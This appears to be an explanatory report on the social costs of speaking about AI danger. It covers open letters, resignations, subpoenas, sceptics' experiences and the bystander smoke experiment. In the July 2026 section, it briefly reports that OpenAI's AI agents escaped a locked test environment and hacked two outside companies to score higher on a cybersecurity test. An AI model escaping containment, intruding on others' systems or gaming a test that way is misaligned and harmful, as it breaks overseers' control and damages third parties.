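# Can people talk openly about the dangers of AI? Social costs, apologies and the spread of ideas

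## What is a social cost, and how has talk of AI danger been received so far?

A social cost is a loss that other people impose on someone for saying something: ridicule, lower standing, lost work or funding, or exclusion. People who warn about artificial intelligence can face such costs, and so can people who think the warnings are overblown. For example, an engineer's team is about to let an AI agent change the company's live systems without a person approving each step. She thinks the plan is dangerous, but nobody else in the planning meeting has said so. If she speaks up, her colleagues may thank her, or they may decide that she holds things up and leave her out of the next project.

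Suppose she speaks up, and the team lead replies that the agent can only reach a copy of the data. She faces a social cost if her colleagues then treat her as a worse engineer for raising the subject. Losing the argument is not itself a social cost, even if the reply was curt or the lead turns out to be wrong. She could easily confuse the two, because losing an argument in front of people stings. A rough test is whether her colleagues still treat her differently in a meeting about something else. The same test works for a colleague who calls the danger exaggerated in a team full of worried people.

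### Norms, silence and the spread of ideas

What she expects to happen depends on the team's social norms, its shared expectations about behaviour. A descriptive norm concerns what people do, for example that nobody in this team brings up AI risk at planning meetings. An injunctive norm concerns what people approve of, for example that her colleagues would think less of someone who did. One can exist without the other, as when a team admires candour but hardly ever practises it. A newcomer who sees only the silence will probably take it for disapproval.

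If she tells the meeting that the plan looks fine, because she fears the reaction, that is preference falsification: stating in public a view other than one's private view because of expected social cost. (Saying nothing is milder, though the room may take it the same way.)

Now suppose that most people at the table share her worry, but each believes the others do not. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early survey of American college students by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most White fraternity members told him privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they kept voting to exclude them because they wrongly felt sure they were outnumbered. The review also describes a case closer to the engineer's meeting, in which students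 who cannot follow a lecture see no raised hands, and each concludes that everyone else understood.

Common knowledge is the opposite condition, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If six of the eight people in the meeting each write to the manager privately about a worry, the worry is widespread but not common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge if one of them says it aloud and the other five agree in front of everybody. A signed open letter makes a worry common knowledge across a whole profession.

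A meme is an idea, phrase or image that spreads as one person copies it from another. In 2026, for example, the phrase "pace the frontier" passed from an employees' letter to the heads of two AI companies within seven weeks. The memetic landscape is the set of competing ideas on a subject, together with the conditions that make some spread and others fade. In 2023, "AI could kill everyone" and "that is marketing" competed for the same headlines, and the fame of the people on each side affected which one spread. The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can support without being dismissed as extreme. If a senator can safely propose audits of AI models but would be ridiculed for proposing to shut down the data centres, then audits are inside the window and a shutdown is outside it.

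AI safety means work and argument aimed at preventing any serious harm from AI. Extinction risk is a narrower term for the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently removes human control. Most of the public debate since 2023 has been about extinction risk.

### Before 2023

Some people worked on AI's dangers long before the subject made the news. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, well before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. But in machine learning as a whole, talk of extinction was poorly regarded. The news site OODA Loop, summarising a 2023 article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, described the idea as "once an extreme view" that had become a mainstream talking point in about six months. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the *Statement on AI Risk*, wrote in 2023 that people still found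 the most severe risks difficult to bring up.

Neither source measured anything, and the Center for AI Safety was offering a remedy for the difficulty it described. Their recollections of low standing are credible, but they do not show how much a researcher actually lost by speaking about AI danger in, say, 2018.

### Two letters in 2023

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the key actors (quoted in GBH, 2023). Staff at the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 29 March, more than 1,100 people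 had signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

The letter drew objections at once, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, mostly answers them. It addresses whether the letter fed the hype about AI, whether it neglected present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and whether other countries would catch up. Some signatories qualified their support, and other people said they had never signed. The institute replied that someone had leaked the letter early and that pranksters or worse had added false names. It also claimed over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

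Most of this was disagreement in the sense given above. People rejected the proposal, sometimes sharply, but some of them shared the worry behind it. Amodei, for example, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared research on the weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

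The second letter, published on 30 May 2023, was one sentence long. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. This time the organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact.

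The sentence contained no policy, which is probably why so many competitors signed it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. The preamble explained that the organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took it seriously. In other words, they thought that part of the problem was what experts believed about one another.

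The reception was more personal than it had been in March. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that "ghost stories are contagious" (quoted by OODA Loop), and Meta's AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous". Objecting to a six-month pause doesn't criticise the speaker's character, but "marketing ploy" questions the speaker's honesty and "ghost stories" the speaker's judgement. Such labels can affect how colleagues see a person afterwards. Hinton and the company heads could shrug them off, but a doctoral student looking for a first job might have been less sure of doing so. The doubters took a risk too, since by then they were contradicting executives at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, some of the largest employers in their field.

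### The quieter period, and a book

Then the subject faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published in March of that year, tells the story in a few lines: tens of thousands signed a letter, famous scientists toured the world with warnings, and then people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. (The Centre describes the signatories of the pause letter as "experts", which is generous, as the letter's web page invites visitors to add their names.)

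Amodei gave a similar account in a long essay of January 2026. He held that "doomerism", his word for exaggerated talk of AI catastrophe, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fashion then shifted to AI's opportunities, which he thought a mistake because real danger was "considerably closer" than in 2023. Semafor summed up the essay as a warning against both doomerism and dismissiveness. Amodei's account and the earlier one are impressions, not counts of articles or speeches, but they agree that talk of danger declined and that this had little to do with anyone refuting the argument.

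During this quiet, in 2025, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the present course of AI development will almost certainly end in human extinction. The Centre, a sympathetic host, introduced its interview with Soares by noting that not everyone finds the arguments convincing, but recommended hearing him out "if there's even a chance he's right".

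### July 2026: the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

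*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models, appeared a week after the disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and produce results faster than anyone could understand or control them, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need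 for coordination, the same purpose the Center for AI Safety had given three years earlier.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not want any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nolan also found the language careful and slightly vague. The request was easy to misread, and the headline of a CNN wire story on ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described it as a call for a slowdown.

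In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought the letter's vagueness was deliberate and right. He thought the drafters won signatures by separating preparation from action, writing "pace" instead of earlier campaigners' "pause", and leaving the full danger unstated. Soares, whose comments thezvi reprinted, called the result "softpedaling" and compared it to engineers describing a bridge that may collapse as an opportunity for better commutes.

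Some signatories expected disapproval. One OpenAI employee added a note to "my accelerationist followers", meaning people who want AI built as fast as possible, and promised to oppose any permanent pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, so employees who signed were soon on the same side as their employer. They were also a small share of the staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprinted, compared the names on the website with staff totals from LinkedIn. He counted 546 signatories at Anthropic (nearly one employee in ten), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9 percent), or about 4 percent across the three companies. The other 96 percent must include people who disagreed and people who never saw the letter, and perhaps people who were afraid to sign, but we can't tell from the list how many belong to each group.

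### From September to December 2026

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees had. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Reece (2026), a software developer who prefers OpenAI's products, wrote in the blog post *Pacing the frontier* that the two men rarely agree and that "this feels big".

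Amodei complained in the same essay that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype, regulatory capture and "doomerism". Eight months earlier, he had used the word "doomerism" against other people. People seem to apply it to anyone slightly more worried about AI than they are.

Suspicion of motive also persisted. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that a race costing billions may simply make a poor sales pitch. The accusations intensified after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with principles for federal legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, highlighted its disclosure that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still called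 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, praised Amodei for writing publicly but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. A sceptical blogger, in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, and that the company had already disclosed it to investors in October as a business risk. The company's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the news, though the blogger concedes that index funds had to buy that day anyway. The point about checking is strong,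 but it bears on whether to believe a company and has little force against an employee with no shares to sell.

Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building in Washington, which suggests that the Overton window had moved there as well. But people who warn about AI may soon face a new penalty. In November many forecasters moved their dates for runaway AI progress forward, some of them to 2027. In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi predicted that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will call everyone who thought it possible "discredited". He claimed that some were already preparing to do this, partly to frighten others out of giving warnings. He is describing his opponents, and he names none of them in that passage. He also grants that a forecaster whose prediction fails should lose some credibility. That loss becomes a social cost when people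 treat one missed date as a reason to stop listening to anyone who worries about AI.

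## What does it cost to voice concern about AI, and who pays?

The best-documented losses are financial, and they fell mostly on people who left AI companies. Damage to people's standing among colleagues is probably far more common, but almost all the evidence for it is self-reported. Some of the people reporting it doubt the danger, and some work for the companies that others accuse of causing it.

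### Machine learning researchers

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, tried to explain why machine learning researchers talked so little about general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He wrote that researchers who became worried usually didn't tell their colleagues, because general AI sounded weird and colleagues might take the worry as an attack on their field. According to Bensinger, some researchers avoided the subject by arguing about whether "general AI" was the right term, some by putting the question off to an indefinite future, and some by calling it irresponsible to speculate at all. That last objection could also apply to doubters, since arguing that general AI is a century away is speculation too.

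Bensinger thought pay explained only a small part of why researchers held back. They could say much more without coming close to losing their jobs, and many had other good jobs to go to. In his view, the risk was that they would look like outsiders.

A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory replied with a first-hand account. The researcher's group worked on nothing resembling general AI, but mentioning its dangers was a faux pas even over lunch. It was distracting, because the question could easily absorb people who had other work to do. It was rude, because it implied that work they cared about might be harmful. It was also low status, because colleagues associated the subject with a particular online crowd whose politics they distrusted and who, they felt, seemed to rank a speculative danger above injustice to people alive now.

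In this report, a reputation for bad politics counts as a social cost because it carries over into a person's other meetings. A colleague who would rather have a quiet lunch than talk about AI does not impose a social cost.

The same researcher pointed out that the machine learning community did enforce moral rules. In June 2022 the AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than three million threads from a message board notorious for racism and let it post over 30,000 messages there without identifying it as a bot. Within a day, prominent computer scientists had signed a letter condemning him. The researcher argued that their wider social circle already regarded hate speech as a serious harm but did not yet see loss of control over AI that way.

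This testimony is vivid, but it is one person's memory, and the researcher worded the colleagues' objections for them, with some satire. Other people in the discussion had more ordinary explanations. One did not find the arguments for AI danger very strong, and suspected that they looked widely accepted only because the people who accept them keep discussing them. Another thought that unusual technical ideas always take a long time to reach people outside a specialism. Either could be true alongside Bensinger's account. If so, some of the people who were silent in 2022 gave nothing up by it, because they had nothing they wanted to say.

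At least some of this is now out of date. The employees' letter of July 2026 suggests that the signatories' workplaces no longer have a rule against mentioning the dangers of AI at lunch. But their companies pay people to study those dangers, and two of those companies endorsed the letter. The letter isn't evidence about university groups or firms that use machine learning to rank advertisements, where much less may have changed.

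### Laboratory employees

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk openly about his worries about AI, according to *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. He was 75 and one of the most famous scientists in the field, so he could manage without the job.

Younger employees had more to lose. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then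 released most former employees from the promise.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case, because the company put the penalty for speaking in writing. They covered criticism of any kind, not just talk of AI danger. They could also keep people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying out the threat. Someone who signed in 2023 and stayed quiet kept their shares, and outsiders could not tell that person from a former employee with no complaints.

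Other people left with a public warning and did well. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in the same month and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Within two weeks he had a job at Anthropic. Such a warning can count in a candidate's favor at a rival that prides itself on safety, although this probably helps a well-known safety researcher more than someone in sales.

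The best-known resignation of 2026 shows how hard it can be to say what a person lost. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

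The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had given up his Anthropic equity to leave. Employees there must stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him as saying he had stayed four. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically left after years in the job, when their stock had already vested.

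Coxon's sacrifice was therefore real and unusual, but it was not a penalty for speaking. Anyone who left Anthropic after four months would have lost the same shares, whatever their reason. Kokotajlo, by contrast, stood to lose shares he had already earned, and only because he would not promise to keep quiet. Still, for people who believe they must resign before they can speak, losing unvested stock is part of the cost of speaking.

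Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Huamani counted two current employees who agreed in public. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this support from inside set the episode apart from earlier resignations. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that a senior person at Anthropic could agree with a very harsh critic under his own name. But considering AI's dangers is part of his job, so engineers who work on releasing AI products may not have the same freedom.

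An Axios headline loosely called Coxon a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win would do later. Whistleblower laws may offer little protection to someone like him, who had a judgement about where the industry was heading but no hidden wrongdoing to report.

He also claimed in his posts that many executives and senior researchers who stayed choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. (The wording here follows two translations, Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* in Turkish and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* in Croatian, which agree on the sense.) Coxon had worked at both companies and was in a position to hear such talk, but he named nobody. If he is right, even people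 with secure and powerful jobs have something to lose by sounding alarmed. It would also mean that many of these executives, who are often accused of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, understate it in public.

### Elected officials

Nate Soares has reported that members of Congress praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to him in private but would not endorse it in public. This fits the idea that politicians fear looking extreme. The gap between their private and public statements is probably real, but fear may not explain all of it. Soares co-wrote the book, so some of the praise may have been politeness. Some members may also have been impressed by the book and worried about AI, but unwilling to endorse the claim that human extinction is almost certain.

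At least one senator, Bernie Sanders, publicly sided with Coxon and promised a bill that would pause AI development and outlaw superintelligence, Huamani reported. Sanders has spent decades defending positions that most of the Senate rejects, and Vermont voters keep re-electing him. A first-term member of Congress from a marginal district might reasonably doubt that speaking out would be as safe for them.

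In August 2025, technology investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. In November, the fund announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

Spending money to defeat a politician over a bill is ordinary politics, closer to winning an argument than to shunning someone. The fund opposed what Bores wanted to do, and he could have voiced the same fears without a bill and attracted much less attention. But a politician deciding whether to speak may not care about the distinction. Every other legislator could see from the announcement that a safety bill could draw heavy spending against them, regardless of how Bores's own race turned out.

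### Advocates and non-profits

People who campaign for AI safety professionally don't usually lose standing at work for raising the subject, because that's their job. The pressure on them comes from outside their organizations. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

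Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk was funding Encode and saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate. OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics, including the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then declined to cover the group.

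The evidence here is stronger than for most other groups, because a subpoena is a dated legal document and neither side denies that OpenAI sent it. They disagree about OpenAI's motive, but that matters less for measuring the burden than for judging OpenAI, because a group with a handful of staff has to pay a lawyer and respond either way.

The episode also produced a rare public statement from an employee about the risk he thought he was taking by speaking. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" that the subpoenas did not seem great. He was criticising his employer's legal tactics, which is more directly provocative than saying that AI is dangerous.

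### Sceptics at safety gatherings

The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio doubts that general AI is coming, but he goes to conferences full of people who expect it. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares this to attending a church service for someone else's faith. He finds the people friendly and well-meaning, and doesn't think they are cynics or frauds. Yet believers made him feel that his doubt showed a lack of imagination, of knowledge about the latest developments, or even of empathy.

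Salvaggio also noticed that people who raised doubts in policy and legal conversations apologised for sounding like sceptics and insisted that they weren't. He writes that a sceptic is "the worst thing you can be in the AI world", and he thinks the apology gives speakers credibility by assuring the group that they still belong.

Salvaggio describes a loss of influence. Someone who wants the meeting to admit that general AI is implausible may be told that this is unhelpful. Someone who wants to discuss how companies use their power may be told that this is political, and that safety should be above politics. People at the conferences he describes saw doubt about AI as a sign of bad politics, just as colleagues at the lunch table in 2022 had seen worry about it.

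Salvaggio does not name a meeting or a speaker, or describe losing work over his views. Some of the pushback he met was presumably just disagreement. He calls the technology "hopelessly stupid", and a listener who replied that he had missed recent developments may simply have believed that he had. The apologies are better evidence of a social penalty, because people who apologise before giving an opinion expect it to count against them, even if they are wrong about how much.

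Other sceptics have had an easier time. In an online discussion among effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people worried about AI, one writer with sceptical leanings reported little social pressure. He wrote that others had mostly ignored his arguments, which he found unfortunate, but had not maligned or censored him much. The community might like some of his other opinions even less than his scepticism, since he would accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction in return for faster progress and was largely comfortable with humans losing control to AI.

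Another participant objected that this writer was a poor test because his actual estimate of the danger was close to the community's median. A third person in the discussion put the chance of human extinction within ten years at about one in a million, and someone that far from the median might be received less warmly.

The most useful remark in the discussion was that if most people in a group favour a $15 minimum wage, those who favour none and those who favour $40 will both feel pressure to moderate their views. Nobody has to intend this pressure, and reducing it takes active effort. It would explain why people worried about AI in an unworried office and unworried people at a safety conference tell such similar stories. It is also a reason to treat both kinds of story with caution, since people at the edge of a group will often feel unfairly treated even when the group is behaving quite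 well.

### People employed at AI companies

The penalties described so far seem to have been side effects, or at least nobody has said they were intended. In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller openly called for social penalties. He argued that people who believe in extinction risk should publicly condemn the individuals who lead, staff, fund and defend the companies trying to build superhuman AI. His reasoning was that most people direct moral judgements at individuals, and will not believe a movement that claims an industry endangers everyone's children but stays friends with its employees. In his view, ten years of polite persuasion had failed. He wanted stigma and ostracism, followed by a way back for employees who quit and told the public what they had seen.

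People who shared Miller's fear objected. One wanted to call the work evil but not the worker, because condemning people closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change gradually. Another had protested outside AI companies and was glad to see some stigma attached to working there, but worried about misjudging an individual, since an apology would hardly make up for telling everyone that the person was evil and should lose all influence.

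Then an alignment researcher at OpenAI joined in and said he was one of the people Miller hoped to deter. By then the discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Much of the researcher's extended family had died in the Holocaust. He found the comparison abhorrent and did not want to deal with people who made it. He wrote that he worked on alignment because he took the risk from AI very seriously.

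So the campaign upset a man whose job was to make AI safer. Miller would not consider this a mistake, because he regards safety work inside these companies as public relations. But anyone who thinks such work is useful should see a loss here, because the researcher had been reading and replying to his employer's critics and now had a reason to stop.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, took a narrower position in a separate exchange. He thought it best to keep social censure out of discussions of substantive questions, such as whether a particular safety technique works. He allowed that censure might be productive elsewhere, but doubted that it helps to treat people as morally reprehensible for breaking a norm that most of society does not yet hold.

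Greenblatt saw no strong social norm against speeding up a technology that you sincerely believe will do good, even if credible people think it could kill everyone. He did see strong norms against hiding that you are doing this and against playing down the risk you privately believe in. By that standard, the heads of AI companies are open to censure unless they have been frank about the danger, but ordinary employees mostly are not.

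Greenblatt's critic replied that norms change because some people enforce them early. For example, a business owner who refuses to work with liars in a trade where lying is normal may build a better network and eventually improve the trade. Greenblatt accepted the example but saw a difference between declining to work with someone and treating that person as morally reprehensible.

Miller and Greenblatt's central disagreement is partly about information. Censure may discourage people from joining AI companies, but it also discourages those already inside from saying what they know, which outsiders need to hear to judge the danger. Greenblatt's rule protects the discussions in which that information is most likely to come out, but it does little for someone who thinks the time for discussion has passed. An argument about whether to censure AI employees is weak evidence of how often they actually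 lose friends or invitations over their jobs.

### Writers who call the problem unsolvable

In the essay *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025), a writer with no position in the field who signs himself "A. Nobody", claims that the AI safety community welcomes pessimism only up to a point. He says people can argue that controlling a superintelligent AI is hard, or that time is short, but anyone who says extinction is inevitable is treated as "a defeatist, a crank, a demotivator". He believes that many researchers privately agree with him and pretend otherwise to keep their funding and reputations.

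As evidence, he describes the response to his main essay, which argues that capitalist competition makes extinction by AI unavoidable. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, it scored minus 13 and received no comments. On Reddit, people called him an imbecile and told him to kill himself. One respected figure answered him "without reading the paper".

Two commenters soon offered other explanations. David Thorstad, a philosopher, wrote that he had downvoted the new essay because of its scepticism about academic rigour and its weak analogy with quantum physics. The essay presents quantum mechanics as a truth that the scientific establishment resisted. Thorstad replied that academics had developed the theory and accepted it after rigorous testing, and that such standards exist because many theories in fundamental physics turn out to be false. Another commenter said he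 had studied the arguments for doom extensively and found them "incredibly weak". He suggested that people were rejecting the essay for that reason, not because its author was an outsider.

funnyfranco thanked Thorstad and told him that his comment exemplified the very problem, because it had not engaged with the central claim. This is where the complaint becomes difficult to accept. He had treated silence as proof that people were avoiding his argument, and now he treated criticism as proof of the same thing. In an earlier essay, A. Nobody had already explained the muted reactions by people's psychological resistance to an argument in which nobody had found a flaw. If every possible response confirms the theory, the responses can't tell us whether it is true.

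In another exchange, he received more substantial criticism from a reader who objected that he had shown only that extinction could happen, not that it will. The reader also pointed out that companies already accept worse performance from their AI systems to avoid offending people, so competition does not always override restraint. funnyfranco called this one of the more thoughtful responses he had received and answered that, given enough time, "could" becomes "will", but the reader was not persuaded. That step needs an argument, because it holds only if the yearly chance of extinction does not shrink towards zero.

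The report's rough test, whether people treat the speaker differently on other subjects, helps sort these reactions. Thorstad's comment is disagreement. The messages urging suicide are abuse, and they count as a social cost even if the essay is entirely wrong. The score of minus 13 is harder to classify. A downvote can mean "this is badly argued" or "we don't want this here", and the author cannot tell which. The score may also affect him beyond this essay, because LessWrong limits how often people with low scores can post.

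*An Anecdote*, a post by another newcomer to a forum for effective altruists, describes the same uncertainty. The newcomer argued that unsafe AI is already here, because the people whose words trained it are unsafe, and the score fell within hours without a single comment. The newcomer briefly considers whether the argument was baseless, then decides that it more likely did not fit the community's usual way of thinking. A one-sentence explanation from a downvoter might have settled the question. Nobody owes a stranger an explanation, but without one, people can believe whichever account they prefer.

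On whether researchers hide their despair, funnyfranco admits that he can only imagine the pressure on someone inside the field. Coxon worked with AI executives, so his claim that they were frightened is better evidence, but even he did not say that they had given up.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Nearly all the evidence above comes from people who spoke up and had something to tell afterwards. Journalists report resignations, and forums attract people with a grievance. People who kept quiet are mostly missing, such as a researcher who avoided the subject at lunch for five years. So are people who raised a concern without any trouble, such as an engineer whose manager replied "fair point".

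These gaps bias the evidence in opposite directions. People who expect the heaviest penalties are the most likely to stay silent, so the worst penalties may never be reported. People who spoke without consequences are also missing, which makes speaking look more dangerous than it is. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. More testimony of the same kind could show that penalties occur in more places, but it would not correct either error or help a worried engineer estimate her own risk.

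To measure how voicing concern affects people's careers, a researcher would have to follow everyone in a complete group. The signatories of the July 2026 letter are one such group. A researcher could compare their promotions, pay and departures over the next few years with those of similar colleagues who did not sign. Even then, at OpenAI and Anthropic the comparison would mostly measure the effects of speaking with the employer's approval.

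## Why do people stay quiet about a danger they see?

Asking people why they kept quiet would fill only part of that gap, because they are often wrong about their reasons. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran into this problem in the 1960s when they let smoke into a waiting room and watched to see who would mention it.

### The smoke experiment

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at a city university. The students first had to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. While they were writing, white smoke started coming through a vent in the wall and kept coming. The experimenters ended the trial if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, when it was thick enough to blur the room.

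Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75 percent) reported the smoke. Another ten students each sat with two actors, who noticed the smoke and carried on writing, and only one of those ten reported it. The rest sat in eight groups of three with no actors, and in five of those groups nobody reported it. According to a psychology textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, three-quarters of the lone students had reported the smoke after four minutes, compared with only 12 percent of the groups (one in eight).

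A group of three has three chances to produce a report, so the groups did even worse compared with lone students than the raw rates suggest. If each member had a 25 percent chance of staying put, as a lone student did, all three would stay put in only 1.6 percent of groups (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Somebody would then have reported the smoke in 98.4 percent of groups, or practically all eight, but somebody did so in only three.

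The 75 percent figure comes from only 24 students, so the true rate could be lower. But even if it were 50 percent, a result of three or fewer groups in eight would occur by chance only about once in 800 attempts. Three groups in eight is roughly what we would expect if each member had a 14 percent chance of reporting, which is close to the one in ten who reported in front of the actors.

Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room, which is very hard to believe given how students behaved when they were alone.

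Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while he worked out what the smoke was, saw that the other two looked calm, and concluded that it was harmless. This is pluralistic ignorance, but it need not involve preference falsification, because a student who has convinced himself that the smoke is steam is no longer hiding any alarm. The same could be true of someone in a planning meeting who briefly felt uneasy about an AI agent, looked around the table and stopped feeling uneasy.

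### How well the finding has held up

In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed more than 50 studies of bystanders and concluded that individuals are less likely to help when others are present. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, did not dispute this, but rechecked their data and found a small arithmetical mistake that matters for the victim's chance of getting help from somebody. That chance does not have to fall in a larger group, because there are more people who might act.

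The chance that someone in a group would help depended on whether the bystanders could see or talk to one another. When they were in separate rooms and only knew that others were present, somebody helped in 89 percent of groups, while 82 percent of lone bystanders helped. When they could see or talk to one another, groups did worse than lone bystanders in paired comparisons, although larger groups did no worse than smaller ones. Stalder found a similar pattern in studies of requests for help sent online. When a request went to more people, each was less likely to reply, but the sender was more likely to get a reply from someone.

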